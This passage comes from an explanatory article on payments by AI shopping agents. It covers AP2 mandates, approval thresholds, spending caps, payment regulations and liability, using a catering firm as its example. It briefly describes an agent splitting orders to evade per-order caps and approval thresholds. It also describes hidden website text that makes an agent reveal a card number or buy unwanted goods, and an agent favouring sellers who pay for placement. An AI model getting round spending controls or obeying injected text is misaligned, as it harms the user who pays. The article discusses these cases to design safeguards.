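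When the user will be absent, the agent drafts open mandates, and the user signs them on the trusted surface before leaving. The agent shops, obtains a signed basket and signs the closed mandates with its own key. It then presents the open and closed mandates together. The verifiers check the signatures and compare the purchase with each constraint. If any check fails, they return a signed rejection. These checks must run in ordinary, predictable code even if the seller uses a language model to talk to customers.

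The user therefore consents to an exact basket only when present. An absent user has consented to a range of baskets, and the agent selects one of them by signing it.

Older accounts of AP2 use different names. The first version, which Google published in September 2025, had a Cart Mandate for a basket the user approved and an Intent Mandate for instructions the user gave in advance. Roughly, the closed Checkout Mandate has replaced the Cart Mandate, and the open mandates have replaced the Intent Mandate.

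AP2 is not yet an industry standard. In 2026, Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a specification it developed with Google to work alongside AP2. Verifiable Intent links signed records of the cardholder's identity, the cardholder's instruction and the agent's purchase, so that a card network can trace a payment back to what the person authorised. The two specifications overlap considerably, but AP2 mainly covers which company has to receive and check which mandate, while Verifiable Intent mainly covers how the records form a chain of evidence. The alliance's members may change both before they agree on a standard, so a firm that builds on version 0.2 should expect to revise its software.

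### A mandate for the weekly fish order

In plain words, the manager's instruction for the Friday lunch might read as follows.

> Our agent may place one order for 28 to 32 kg of fresh salmon with either of our two usual fishmongers. The fish must reach our kitchen by seven on Friday morning. The agent may spend up to $1,000, including delivery, on the company card. This permission ends at noon on Thursday. The agent must ask the manager before ordering if the seller offers a substitute or doesn't allow free cancellation up to noon on Thursday, or if the client hasn't confirmed the lunch.

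This example is about who could check each part. The numbers are only illustrative, and how large a limit should be is a separate question.

| Condition | Where it belongs | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 to 32 kg of fresh salmon, no substitutes | Open Checkout Mandate | The fishmonger |
| At the kitchen by seven on Friday | Open Checkout Mandate | The fishmonger |
| Up to $1,000, on the company card | Open Payment Mandate | The credential provider and the card network |
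| Ends at noon on Thursday | Both | Everyone who receives them |
| Free cancellation until noon on Thursday | Open Checkout Mandate, if the basket states the deadline | The fishmonger, or otherwise the firm |
| Client has confirmed the lunch | The firm's own rules | The firm |

Putting the price ceiling in the Payment Mandate makes sense because, under AP2, the agent shows each verifier only the constraints that verifier needs. So the fishmonger doesn't have to learn that the firm would pay $1,000 for fish that usually costs $900.

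The fishmonger's software checks whether the fishmonger's own basket meets the buyer's conditions. This creates a slight conflict of interest, because the fishmonger earns money if the basket passes. The signatures reduce the problem, since anyone handling a later dispute can rerun the checks. But the firm would still be without the right fish on Friday, so its own software should check the basket before the agent signs.

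The current version of AP2 also limits the use of advance approval for repeated orders. Once an agent has presented an open mandate, it may present another only after a rejection. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several baskets with one mandate. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Unless a constraint provides for repeat orders, the manager would therefore probably have to sign a new mandate every Monday. This would take as many signatures as approving the basket every Wednesday, although the manager could choose when to sign.

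Weekly signing does have the advantage of limiting how often a mistake is repeated. Suppose the agent misreads the manager's request and drafts the mandate for 80 kg instead of 30, and the manager signs without noticing. A one-week mandate would result in one wrong order, while a one-year mandate could result in one every Friday until somebody notices the surplus in the freezer. The manager should therefore read an instruction at least as carefully as a basket.

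### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, thinks that even a properly signed mandate leaves out something important. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Wagman starts from the claim that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". AP2 offers some support for this claim, noting that an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandates when the user approves the finished basket.

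Still, the claim is too strong for many purchases. Comparing fishmongers might take the chef twenty minutes, while approving the result takes thirty seconds, so an agent that does the comparing saves most of the work even if it always asks for approval. The claim fits the napkins better, because the firm buys the same ones from the same seller each time. There is little to compare, and approval is most of the remaining work.

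Wagman also argues that approval of every purchase won't and shouldn't last, because people will approve the instruction instead of each transaction. OpenAI's plans for Wallet point in that direction. But Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that when Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June, they said users would be able to set approval requirements as well as spending caps and merchant restrictions. Users may therefore still require approval of individual purchases for some orders. For a firm that buys both napkins and wedding dinners, that would be more useful than one rule for everything.

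Payment systems depend on the assumption that a person decides at the moment of payment that they want the purchase. If approval moves to the instruction, the agent makes that decision instead. A signed mandate can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. Wagman writes that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that today's systems can verify only the first.

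Her example is a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorised and every company delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for.

A delivery booking is a better test because it contains no obvious mistake. Suppose the catering firm needs a refrigerated van for a banquet in June, and the manager signs a mandate that lets the agent book one for up to $250. A courier offers a van for $180 with no refund, or for $210 with free cancellation until the evening before. The agent books the $180 option. The client then cancels the banquet, and the firm has paid for a van it can't use.

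Every check in AP2 would have passed, because the courier offered the right vehicle on the right day, the price was within the limit and the signatures were valid. It also isn't clear that the agent chose badly. If p is the probability that the client cancels in time for a refund, the refundable van costs 210 × (1 − p) dollars on average, while the nonrefundable van always costs $180. The two costs are equal when p is about 14 percent. The cheaper van is probably the better choice for a confirmed wedding, but probably not for a banquet that the client is still considering.

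So the right choice depended on how likely the client was to cancel, which the mandate didn't mention. Wagman is right that the price limit didn't settle it, but her slogan is too absolute. A mandate for "a refrigerated van up to $250" does authorise some judgment, because the agent has to pick a van. An instruction that left nothing to judge would name one van from one courier at one price, and signing it would amount to approving a single purchase. The manager's mistake was to let the agent choose between refundable and nonrefundable options without telling it how.

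Approving each purchase wouldn't necessarily have prevented this loss either. If the screen had shown only a courier, a refrigerated van and a total of $180, the manager might well have liked the price and approved it. To make a better decision, the manager would have needed to see that the purchase was nonrefundable or that there was a $210 alternative, and preferably both.

Outside incentives are even harder to detect. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman points out that a platform that earns money from sellers would have a conflict of interest that users can't see. Suppose the agent always picks the fishmonger that pays for placement. As long as the fish costs less than $1,000, the basket meets every constraint, and a manager who approves it on a phone doesn't see the better offer the agent passed over. Wagman therefore wants enforceable rules about whose interests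 an agent serves and settled rules about who bears the loss when it misjudges.

### Letting the mandate say when to ask

One could reply that the manager in the van example should have put the missing condition into the mandate. Wagman similarly wants mandates to include the user's priorities and the conditions that require escalation, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." The agent can then handle ordinary purchases alone and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

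The first version of AP2 included something similar. In the code Google published with it, the Intent Mandate had an optional setting that required items to be refundable and another that required the user to confirm the basket. Version 0.2 lets developers define new constraints, as long as they specify a unique type, a data format and an exact evaluation method for each one.

For the van, the constraint could be that the firm can cancel for free until six the evening before. The courier's basket would include the cancellation deadline, and a program would compare the two times. If the basket included no deadline, the program should treat the booking as nonrefundable. The agent could then take the finished basket to the trusted surface and ask the manager to approve it directly. The firm would thus use AP2's process for absent users on ordinary bookings and its process for present users on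 the exceptions.

Wagman's sample condition would be too broad for a kitchen. Most fresh food becomes nonrefundable at some point before delivery, so an agent that asked about everything nonrefundable would ask about nearly every order of fish, meat and cream. Under the mandate for the Friday lunch, the agent contacts the manager about the order only if the terms are worse than the fishmonger's normal free cancellation until noon on Thursday.

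Some conditions also depend on facts that only the firm has. For the van, the best rule would be to ask about nonrefundable bookings unless the client has paid a deposit. The courier can't check whether the client has paid, and shouldn't have that information, so the firm's own software has to look up the deposit in its records before the agent signs anything. If the only check is an instruction to the language model, the firm is relying on the same model that may have misjudged the booking to determine when to ask.

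The way agents present mandates has a similar weakness. For now, AP2 leaves the agent to work out which mandates and which of their constraints apply to a given basket. This protects the user's privacy, but a seller can evaluate only the constraints it sees. An agent that wrongly treated the cancellation rule as irrelevant might not show it to the courier. A verifier could guard against this by requiring certain constraints for certain kinds of goods.

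The Legal Context Protocol records the contract terms that apply to an agent's purchase, and it stops purchases that are unfamiliar or high in value. It would stop the caterer's first order from an unknown Canadian smokehouse, or a $2,400 order of salmon for a wedding. It might well miss the van booking, because $180 is a small amount and the firm may have used the same courier for years. The record would still show that the booking was nonrefundable when the agent made it, and the manager could add a condition for next time.

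A list of conditions can't cover every problem, because the person writing it has to think of each one beforehand. Few people would think to tell an agent that a beach hotel should be near the beach. For repeat orders, the firm can catch some of the problems the list misses by comparing each new basket with the last one a person approved. If the fishmonger stops giving credit for short weight, the agent's software can flag the change even though nobody wrote a rule about it. The $2,400 order for the Harper wedding has no earlier order to compare with, so the manager should approve that basket directly.

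## How large an order needs approval, and how much an agent may spend

The $1,000 ceiling in the mandate for the Friday lunch was only an example. To replace it with a figure it can justify, the catering firm has to set both an approval threshold and a spending limit. If an order's value is above the approval threshold, a person must approve it before it goes ahead. The spending limit is a cap the agent cannot exceed, whether or not anyone is looking.

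The approval threshold and the spending limit need different reasoning. To set the threshold, the firm asks whether reviewing an order is, on average, worth the manager's time. To set the limit, it asks how much it could afford to lose if the agent went wrong for days and nobody noticed. A firm that uses one figure for both will probably get one of them wrong. A figure of $200 would prevent the agent from ever buying the wedding salmon, while $2,400 would let it buy that much in napkins without approval.

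### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an order contains an error, and L the loss if the wrong order goes through. Without review, the firm loses p × L on average. A reviewer who catches a share k of the errors reduces this to p × (1 − k) × L, but each review costs c in the manager's time and d in delay. Review is the cheaper choice when

c + d + p × (1 − k) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

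p × k × L > c + d

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. The break-even loss is therefore (c + d) / (p × k). If a wrong order costs the firm the full order value, this is also the approval threshold.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives almost the same rule for deciding whether a person should check a figure that software has read from an invoice or bank statement. In Lonkar's version, q is the chance that the figure is correct and r is the chance that it is still wrong after review. Review is worthwhile when c + r × L < (1 − q) × L. Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p × (1 − k) gives p × k × L > c, which is the caterer's rule without the delay. Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to include queueing delay. The paper is purely theoretical, so it supports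 the logic of the rule but not the numbers a firm might put into it.

To illustrate the rule, suppose 3 percent of the agent's orders contain an error and the manager catches 60 percent of those errors. Suppose also that a review takes the manager five minutes, which costs $4 at $48 an hour. Each review then prevents an average loss of 1.8 percent of the order value.

| Delay cost | Share of errors caught | Break-even order value |
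|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $222 |
| $15 | 60% | $1,056 |
| None | 20% | $667 |
| $15 | 20% | $3,167 |

The $15 could represent a one-in-twenty chance that waiting for approval makes the firm miss the fishmonger's deadline and pay $300 more elsewhere. With that delay and a manager who catches only 20 percent of errors, even the $2,400 wedding salmon falls below the threshold. Asking early enough to avoid the delay would cut the threshold by almost 80 percent, while finding a reviewer who catches three times as many errors would cut it by two thirds.

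Suppose 20 of the firm's 100 weekly orders are above $222 and average $600, and the other 80 average $30. Reviewing the 20 large orders costs $80 and prevents $216 of losses on average, while reviewing the 80 small ones costs $320 and prevents $43. The firm thus gains $136 a week if the manager reviews only the large orders, and loses $141 if the manager reviews every order.

Even this probably makes reviewing everything look better than it is, because it assumes the manager reviews the hundredth request as carefully as the first. If more requests make the manager less attentive, k falls for the salmon as well as the napkins.

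### The loss may be far from the price

The rule sets a threshold for the loss, which the firm has to convert into an order value. For fresh fish, the loss is fairly close to the order value. If the agent orders the wedding salmon for the wrong Friday and the kitchen resells it for $800, the firm loses $1,600. If replacement fish also costs $600 more than usual at short notice, the loss rises to $2,200, not counting any damage to the client relationship.

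A mistaken order of napkins might waste only 10 percent of the price, because the firm can use them later, so the $222 loss would come from an order of about $2,200. A single threshold for both products will therefore be too high for fish or too low for napkins.

The chance of error varies too. If the agent gets 10 percent of first orders from new suppliers wrong, the threshold for those orders falls to $67. If it gets 0.5 percent of repeat orders wrong, the threshold for repeat orders rises to $1,333. Sorting orders by supplier and type of goods may matter more than calculating any one threshold precisely.

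The price of the $11 tub of pesto with cashews is almost irrelevant to whether the order needs approval. Suppose such an order has a one-in-a-thousand chance of putting a guest in hospital, at a cost of $50,000. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of these errors prevents an average loss of $30 per order for $4 of work. But the probability and the hospital cost are both guesses, and a price for somebody's health is a poor basis for a kitchen rule. Lonkar advises using monetary estimates only where evidence supports them, and ranking errors by severity otherwise. The rule that food for a guest with an allergy always needs approval avoids having to make these estimates.

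Lonkar also proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on the most critical measure. For example, an agent that buys a lot of napkins could get nearly all its orders right while often making mistakes with allergens. Lonkar proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of mistake, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it.

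The break-even rule also treats a 3 percent chance of losing $2,400 as the same as a certain loss of $72. This is reasonable for a company that places thousands of such orders. A small caterer with $5,000 in the bank should require approval for smaller orders than the rule suggests, since one bad week could leave it unable to pay its staff.

### Good orders that the reviewer refuses

A reviewer can also refuse an order that was right. The manager might not recognise a new fishmonger's name and reject the salmon, or "correct" a quantity that the chef had changed that morning. Let f be the share of good orders that the reviewer refuses, and G the cost of each wrong refusal. Review then pays when

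p × k × L > c + d + (1 − p) × f × G

If the manager refuses 2 percent of good orders and each refusal costs $100, these refusals add an average of $1.94 to the cost of a review. With no delay cost, the approval threshold rises from $222 to $330.

The result is much worse if a wrong refusal costs as much as a wrong order, as it might when the kitchen is left without a main course. Review then loses money at every order value once the manager refuses more than about 1.9 percent of good orders. The threshold is this low because the agent in this example places 97 good orders for every three bad ones, so the manager has many more chances to refuse a good order than to catch a bad one.

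In practice, most wrong refusals should cost much less, because the agent can ask again. The firm can help by letting the manager ask the chef a question instead of approving or refusing, and by sending refused orders back to the chef straight away. These steps won't help if the refusal arrives ten minutes before the fishmonger's deadline.

### What a firm can measure

A firm can easily measure how much of a reviewer's time each review takes by timing the gap between opening a request and answering it, then adding an allowance for the interruption. Measuring the effects of delay takes more work. The firm can record how long each order waited, then look for missed deadlines, higher prices and emergency purchases that followed.

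To estimate the error rate, someone has to compare the chef's requests with the finished orders, including those that nobody reviewed. When a test finds no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which Lonkar calls the rule of three. A week of 100 perfect orders is therefore compatible with the 3 percent error rate in the example. At that pace, showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 orders without an error, or 30 weeks.

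The true number is probably higher, because the orders aren't independent. Forty perfect orders from the same napkin seller are little evidence of how the agent handles fish orders. Lonkar gives a similar warning about invoices from a single supplier. The evidence also goes out of date, and Lonkar recommends testing again after any change to the model or its instructions. An agent with a good record in June may therefore need a new record after an update in July.

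The share of errors that the manager catches is harder to estimate, because errors are rare. If the manager reviews 20 orders a week and 3 percent are wrong, only about 30 errors a year reach the manager, and nobody notices some of those. The firm can learn faster by adding a few deliberately wrong baskets to the manager's queue, as long as its software can never send them to a supplier. It should also count the good orders that the manager refuses. Lonkar argues that firms should measure both rates, because the presence of a human checkpoint is not enough evidence of safety.

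The firm can estimate ordinary losses from its own records of credits, wasted food and replacement purchases. Those records are not enough to estimate losses from rare disasters, because a small firm may never have had one.

If the error rate is between 1 and 5 percent, and the manager catches between 20 and 80 percent of errors, the threshold without delay could be anywhere from $100 to $2,000. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for choosing between thresholds of $220 and $250.

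Lonkar's model also caps the share of cases sent to people at what they can handle. A manager with an hour a week can do 12 five-minute reviews. If the rule selects 20 orders a week, the firm should find the other 40 minutes or let the agent place fewer kinds of orders. Raising the threshold just to clear the queue would mean accepting losses greater than the cost of the reviews.

### Five ways to cap spending

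The approval threshold protects the firm only if the software recognises which orders to stop and the manager answers sensibly. A spending limit works even when both fail, as long as the agent can't change it. An instruction to the agent to spend less than $500 a day doesn't count as such a limit. The limit has to be set with the card issuer or payment provider, or in ordinary software that the agent can't edit.

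| Limit | Example | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | $500 | The price of one purchase | The agent places many smaller orders |
| Per period | $500 a day | Total spending in the period | The agent spends the full amount again the next day |
| Per supplier | $600 a week | What one seller can take | The seller has a second shop name, or the agent overspends elsewhere |
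| Per category | $300 a week on cleaning supplies | Spending on one kind of goods | The software puts the goods in the wrong category |
| Number of orders | 20 a day | How often a mistake can repeat | A few large orders use up the budget |

The easiest way around a per-order limit is to split the order. With a cap of $500, the agent can't buy the $2,400 salmon in one order, but it can place five orders of $480. It could do this without bad intent, because the chef asked for 80 kg, the payment provider refused the first attempt, and smaller orders are an obvious way to finish the task. Splitting a $900 order into five orders of $180 also avoids a $222 approval threshold.

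The firm can catch most split orders by adding up related orders before applying the threshold. For the salmon, its software could total all orders to the same fishmonger for the same delivery day and request approval once the sum passes $222. An agent could still divide the order between two fishmongers, so a daily cap across all suppliers is also useful.

A daily cap also needs a definition of a day. If it resets at midnight, the agent can spend $500 at 11:50 p.m. and another $500 twenty minutes later. Capping spending over any 24-hour period prevents this. The cap needs a rule for refunds too. If each refund restores the agent's budget, an agent that keeps buying and returning goods can place far more than $500 of orders in a day, and the firm pays the return postage each time.

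Category limits on cards are often less precise than they look, because card networks generally classify the merchant rather than the product. A card restricted to grocery shops could still pay for a gift card at the supermarket. If the firm wants to allow fish but exclude gift cards, its own software has to check the items in each order.

A limit on the number of orders helps contain software faults. Suppose the fishmonger's confirmation gets lost and the agent places the order again every minute. At $20 an order, the agent would place 25 orders before reaching a $500 daily cap, while a limit of three orders per supplier per day would stop it after the third.

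These caps should apply to what the agent buys under its standing permission. When the manager approves the wedding salmon, the firm's software can issue a separate authorisation for that basket alone. The firm then doesn't have to raise the agent's everyday limit to $2,400 for one order a month.

### How much the firm could lose before anyone notices

Exposure is the most that the firm can lose before someone notices a problem and stops the agent. It depends on how often people check as well as on the cap. With a limit of $500 a day and a check every seven days, the agent can spend

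$500 × 7 = $3,500

before anyone looks. If someone checks every Monday and Thursday, the longest gap is four days and the figure falls to $2,000. If the bookkeeper looks only at the monthly card statement, it rises to $15,000 over 30 days.

The calculation assumes that the check catches bad orders. If the bookkeeper glances at the list on Monday and misses a week of strange orders, the agent can spend $7,000 before the next check. A useful check compares the orders with what the kitchen requested and received, because the card total may look normal even when the agent has bought the wrong things.

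The cap also works only if every purchase counts towards it. If the fishmonger sends monthly invoices, orders on account don't appear on the card, so a card limit doesn't restrict them. The firm would need to agree a separate limit with the fishmonger or make its own software count account orders when the agent places them.

A firm can also work backward from the loss it could absorb to a daily spending cap. If it could absorb a $2,000 loss and checks once a week, it can allow the agent about $285 a day. If the agent's routine purchases often exceed that, staff will soon want to raise the cap. Checking twice a week is probably better than raising the cap alone, because it would allow $500 a day for the same exposure.

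### Losses that a price cap leaves open

The $3,500 cap limits the agent's spending, but the agent can cause losses much larger than what it spends. Suppose it books an unrefrigerated van for $60 to collect the wedding salmon in July. The booking is well below every limit in the table, but it could spoil $2,400 of fish.

Duties and penalties are also separate from the purchase price. If the firm becomes the importer of a $400 order of smoked salmon, a cap on the card payment to the seller doesn't limit the customs bill that arrives later. For the $15 parcel of leftover butane cartridges, the possible penalty far exceeds the postage. The federal hazardous-materials statute sets a maximum civil penalty of $75,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and a higher maximum if someone dies or is seriously hurt. A spending limit also doesn't affect how ill the cashew pesto might make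 a guest.

A contract can also commit the firm to future payments. If the agent rents a coffee machine for $40 a month with a minimum term of 24 months, the first payment is $40 but the total commitment is $960. The software should compare the full $960 with the limit.

Some of these problems call for limits on quantity. Flour costs about a dollar a kilogram, so a $500 cap lets the agent buy half a tonne for a kitchen that has room for 50 kg. A 50 kg limit would catch that order. Quantity limits also catch unit mistakes, such as ordering 30 cases of lemons when the chef asked for 30 lemons.

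Limits on goods work best as a list of what the agent may buy, because nobody can list everything it shouldn't. The standing permission could name napkins, flour and tinned tomatoes, and the agent would need approval for anything else. Limits on contract terms could require refrigerated transport for fish, delivered duty paid terms for imports, no automatic renewal, and free cancellation until a stated time. A mandate can include many of these conditions alongside the price ceiling.

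Such limits make a large loss less likely but do not cap its size. A refrigerated van can still break down and spoil its cargo. The firm should therefore not say the agent has "a maximum risk of $500", even if $500 is the most it can pay a supplier.

### Limits that already exist for people and payments

Regulators have been setting thresholds of this kind for years, and their figures differ enormously.

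| Rule | Current limit | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| EU exemption for small online payments | €30 per payment, with a further limit of €100 in total or five payments since the last authentication | Starts each payment |
| India's rules for recurring payments | ₹15,000 per payment, or ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills | Registers the arrangement and authenticates the first payment |
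| US federal micro-purchases | $15,000 in most cases | Chooses the goods and makes the purchase |

The EU figures are limits on exceptions to strong customer authentication, in which payers prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip this check for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since last authenticating total no more than €100 or number no more than five in a row. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50, €150 and five payments. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* sets the UK limits for online payments at £25, £85 and five payments.

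Combining the limits in this way is a sensible defence against splitting, and a caterer could copy it. Its agent might place small orders without asking until they add up to $300, and then need an approval that resets the count. The caterer also has to decide which payments to count together. A bank asked the European Banking Authority whether the EU limits apply to the whole account or separately to each person authorised to use it. The caterer would face the same question if it had one agent for food and another for couriers, since a $500 daily cap on each allows $1,000 a day in total.

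The €30 figure is a poor guide for the agent's orders because strong authentication is meant to stop someone else from using the customer's account. Card payments with strong authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without it, according to The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). But in about 70 percent of credit-transfer fraud by volume, a criminal deceives customers into authorising the payment themselves, and checking their identity doesn't prevent this. It also doesn't prevent an agent with valid credentials from making a mistake, such as buying salmon for the wrong Friday.

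Another exemption in the regulation is closer to the break-even rule because it allows a higher threshold when the fraud rate is lower. A provider may skip authentication for larger payments if its analysis finds a low risk and its fraud rate is low enough. For card payments, the annex allows up to €100 at a fraud rate of 0.13 percent or less, €250 at 0.06 percent and €500 at 0.01 percent. The caterer's assumed error rate of 3 percent is more than twenty times the highest of these rates, which is another reason not to copy the euro amounts.

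The EU is also replacing its payment law. The Council adopted its position on the new rules on October 29, 2026, but Parliament still has to adopt them, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers reports that the rules would apply 21 months after ratification, so the existing exemptions remain in force for now. The new rules would require payment providers to offer spending limits and blocking features, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. That should make it easier for a small firm to set a cap outside the agent's software.

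India's limits apply to recurring payments, such as subscriptions and bills. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) requires the customer to authenticate when registering the arrangement and for the first payment. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 (less than $200) need no authentication. The bank or other issuer must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each charge, except for some top-ups of toll and transit accounts. The customer can opt out of that payment or cancel the whole arrangement. If the amount varies, the customer can set a maximum.

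Several of these features would suit the caterer's weekly napkins. The manager could approve the first order, set a maximum, and get a message the day before each later one. That would not work for fish, because the fishmonger sets the price at five in the morning. The rupee limit is also meant for a known merchant and an arrangement the customer has already accepted, whereas a shopping agent may choose a different supplier each week. It applies to each payment separately, with no limit on the total. The framework also exempts these payments from other limits the customer has set, so a customer with a low general card limit can't rely on that limit here.

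India's limit is partly a policy choice. Business Standard reported that the central bank raised it from ₹5,000 to ₹15,000 in June 2022, after reviewing how the system worked and what protection customers had. The limit is higher for insurance, mutual funds and credit card bills. A caterer's limits should likewise depend on the type of purchase, with different ones for napkins and fish.

The American micro-purchase threshold is much higher because it determines how much procedure an authorised person must follow when buying something. Below it, a federal official can usually buy goods without seeking competing quotes, often with a government purchase card. The *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* gives the general figure as $15,000 since October 1, 2025. Because a person still decides what to buy, the threshold doesn't support letting software spend $15,000 alone. Federal buying rules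 have also long prohibited officials from splitting a purchase to stay below the threshold, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to AI agents.

The $15,000 threshold comes from an inflation adjustment, not a measurement of mistakes. The threshold rose from $3,000 to $3,500 in October 2015, according to Foley & Lardner's *FAR Thresholds Adjusted for Inflation* (2015), and Congress later raised it to $10,000. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) then raised it to $15,000. The law requires an adjustment every five years based on consumer prices, as the law firm Pillsbury (2025) explains, and amounts of this size are rounded to the nearest $5,000.

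For the caterer, a €30 threshold would stop almost every order larger than the one for napkins, India's general limit would stop the weekly salmon order, and the American threshold would let every order through. No evidence supports a universal dollar threshold at which a person should approve an agent's purchase. Lonkar's result is a reason not to expect one, because the best point for review depends on the size of the loss, the cost of the review and the reviewer's skill.

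### Starting figures for the catering firm

There is no universal figure, so the firm has to start from its own guesses and correct them. If it asks for approvals early enough that delay costs nothing, the assumptions above give a threshold of $222 for fresh food from known suppliers, which it could round down to $200. For goods that keep, where a mistake might waste 30 percent of the price, the threshold is about $740, which it could round down to $700. Imports and other orders that always need approval still go to a person, whatever their price.

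Suppose the agent then places 80 orders a week under its standing permission, at an average of $30 each, or about $340 a day. A cap of $500 in any 24 hours leaves some room for busy days, but a $600 order of tinned tomatoes would need its own authorisation even though it is below the threshold for such goods. A limit of 20 orders a day would stop a repeating fault early. With checks every Monday and Thursday, the agent could spend at most $2,000 between checks.

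After four weeks, the firm might have checked 400 orders against what the chef asked for. If it found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.75 percent, and the threshold would rise to about $890. The firm should hesitate to apply that threshold to fish if most of the 400 orders were for napkins and flour. It could reasonably raise the threshold for napkins and flour first, and keep reviewing salmon orders itself until it has seen the agent place many more of them.

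## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

Even with sensible spending limits, the catering firm's agent will sometimes buy something the firm didn't want. The firm may be able to get its money back from a bank, the seller, the courier or the agent's provider, but its chances depend mainly on what went wrong.

An unauthorised payment is one that nobody with authority allowed. For example, a thief copies the firm's card number and has $2,400 of salmon sent to a restaurant across town. In a failed delivery, the firm authorised the payment, but the fish never came or arrived rotten. An unwanted order, such as the salmon for the wrong Friday, is one that the firm's agent placed with valid credentials and the seller delivered correctly, but that wasn't what the firm wanted.

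An article on Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' articles, calls the hardest of these cases "misauthorized". The buyer delegated some authority to a genuine agent and the seller had good reason to trust the order, but the result went beyond what the buyer thought they had allowed. According to the article, the parties will disagree about how to classify the purchase. A buyer who wants a refund will call it unauthorised, and the seller will call it an ordinary sale that the buyer regrets.

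### What American payment rules cover

The United States has separate rules for consumer bank transfers, credit cards and business bank transfers. Leaving aside refunds that a seller owes under the sales contract, the loss usually falls as follows.

| What happened | Consumer bank transfer (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Business bank transfer (Article 4A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | The bank, apart from the consumer's limited share | The card issuer or the merchant, apart from at most $50 | The bank, unless it followed an agreed security procedure |
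| Failed delivery | The buyer | Usually the merchant if the buyer is a consumer | The buyer |
| Unwanted order | The buyer | The buyer, unless a dispute succeeds | The buyer |

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50, but waiting can raise this to $500 or more. The protection ends when the consumer hands over access voluntarily. According to an official comment in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets someone make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. The consumer remains liable for any further transfers until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

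The comment's examples are a family member and a co-worker, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The definition doesn't mention software, but this probably makes no difference, because the payment counts as authorised whether the consumer or the company behind the agent made it. If the agent is merely the consumer's tool, the consumer made the payment. If the company made it, the consumer had given that company access.

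When someone defrauds an agent, the consumer's liability can depend, oddly, on whether the agent reveals payment details or makes the purchase itself. Suppose hidden text on a website makes the agent reveal a debit card number, and a criminal uses it. The consumer's liability is limited because the criminal obtained access by fraud. If the hidden text instead makes the agent buy a pallet of napkins, the consumer may well have to pay because the agent used access that the consumer had given it.

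Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. The cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders online with only the card number. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* confirms that these rules also cover business cards. However, a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. As with bank transfers, a cardholder who gives someone a card generally has to pay if that person exceeds their authority.

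A firm can also create authority by not objecting. In a federal appeals case published by FindLaw, an employee charged purchases to a company's American Express card without permission. The court held that the company had given the employee apparent authority for later charges by repeatedly paying statements that listed earlier ones. American Express could reasonably assume that the company approved. If the caterer pays its card bill for months without reading it, it may have more trouble disputing the agent's purchases.

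Regulation Z also lets consumers withhold payment from the card issuer when a merchant won't resolve a dispute about goods, normally only if the purchase was over $50 and took place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. Separate rules let them dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. Both rights apply only to consumer credit, so the catering firm can't use them. It can still ask its card issuer to reverse the charge under the card network's dispute rules, which generally cover business cards too.

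Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure for bank transfers, such as a code sent to the manager's phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment binds the customer "whether or not authorized" (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 4A-202*).

The bank must also have followed any written instruction from the customer that restricts payments. The caterer could instruct its bank to refuse transfers above $500 to any supplier not on a list. If the bank then sends $2,400 to an unlisted fishmonger, it can't rely on the security procedure to make the caterer pay. The instruction must not conflict with the account agreement and must reach the bank in time for it to act.

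### Why the unwanted order is the least settled

It is fairly clear that the buyer, rather than the bank, pays for an unwanted order, but much less clear whether the buyer can then recover the money from the agent's provider. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, no statute covers this, so courts will have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

The alert gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the user's instructions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a ticket has to be usable, and most people would probably agree, but the user never mentioned connection times.

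The provider's terms may already decide who bears the loss. The law firm Proskauer's analysis, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, notes that the makers of early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and required users to cover claims arising from the products' use. A court might refuse to enforce hidden or extremely unfair terms. It would probably be less willing to do so for a catering firm than for a consumer, since courts expect businesses to read their contracts.

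### How an agent's order becomes a contract

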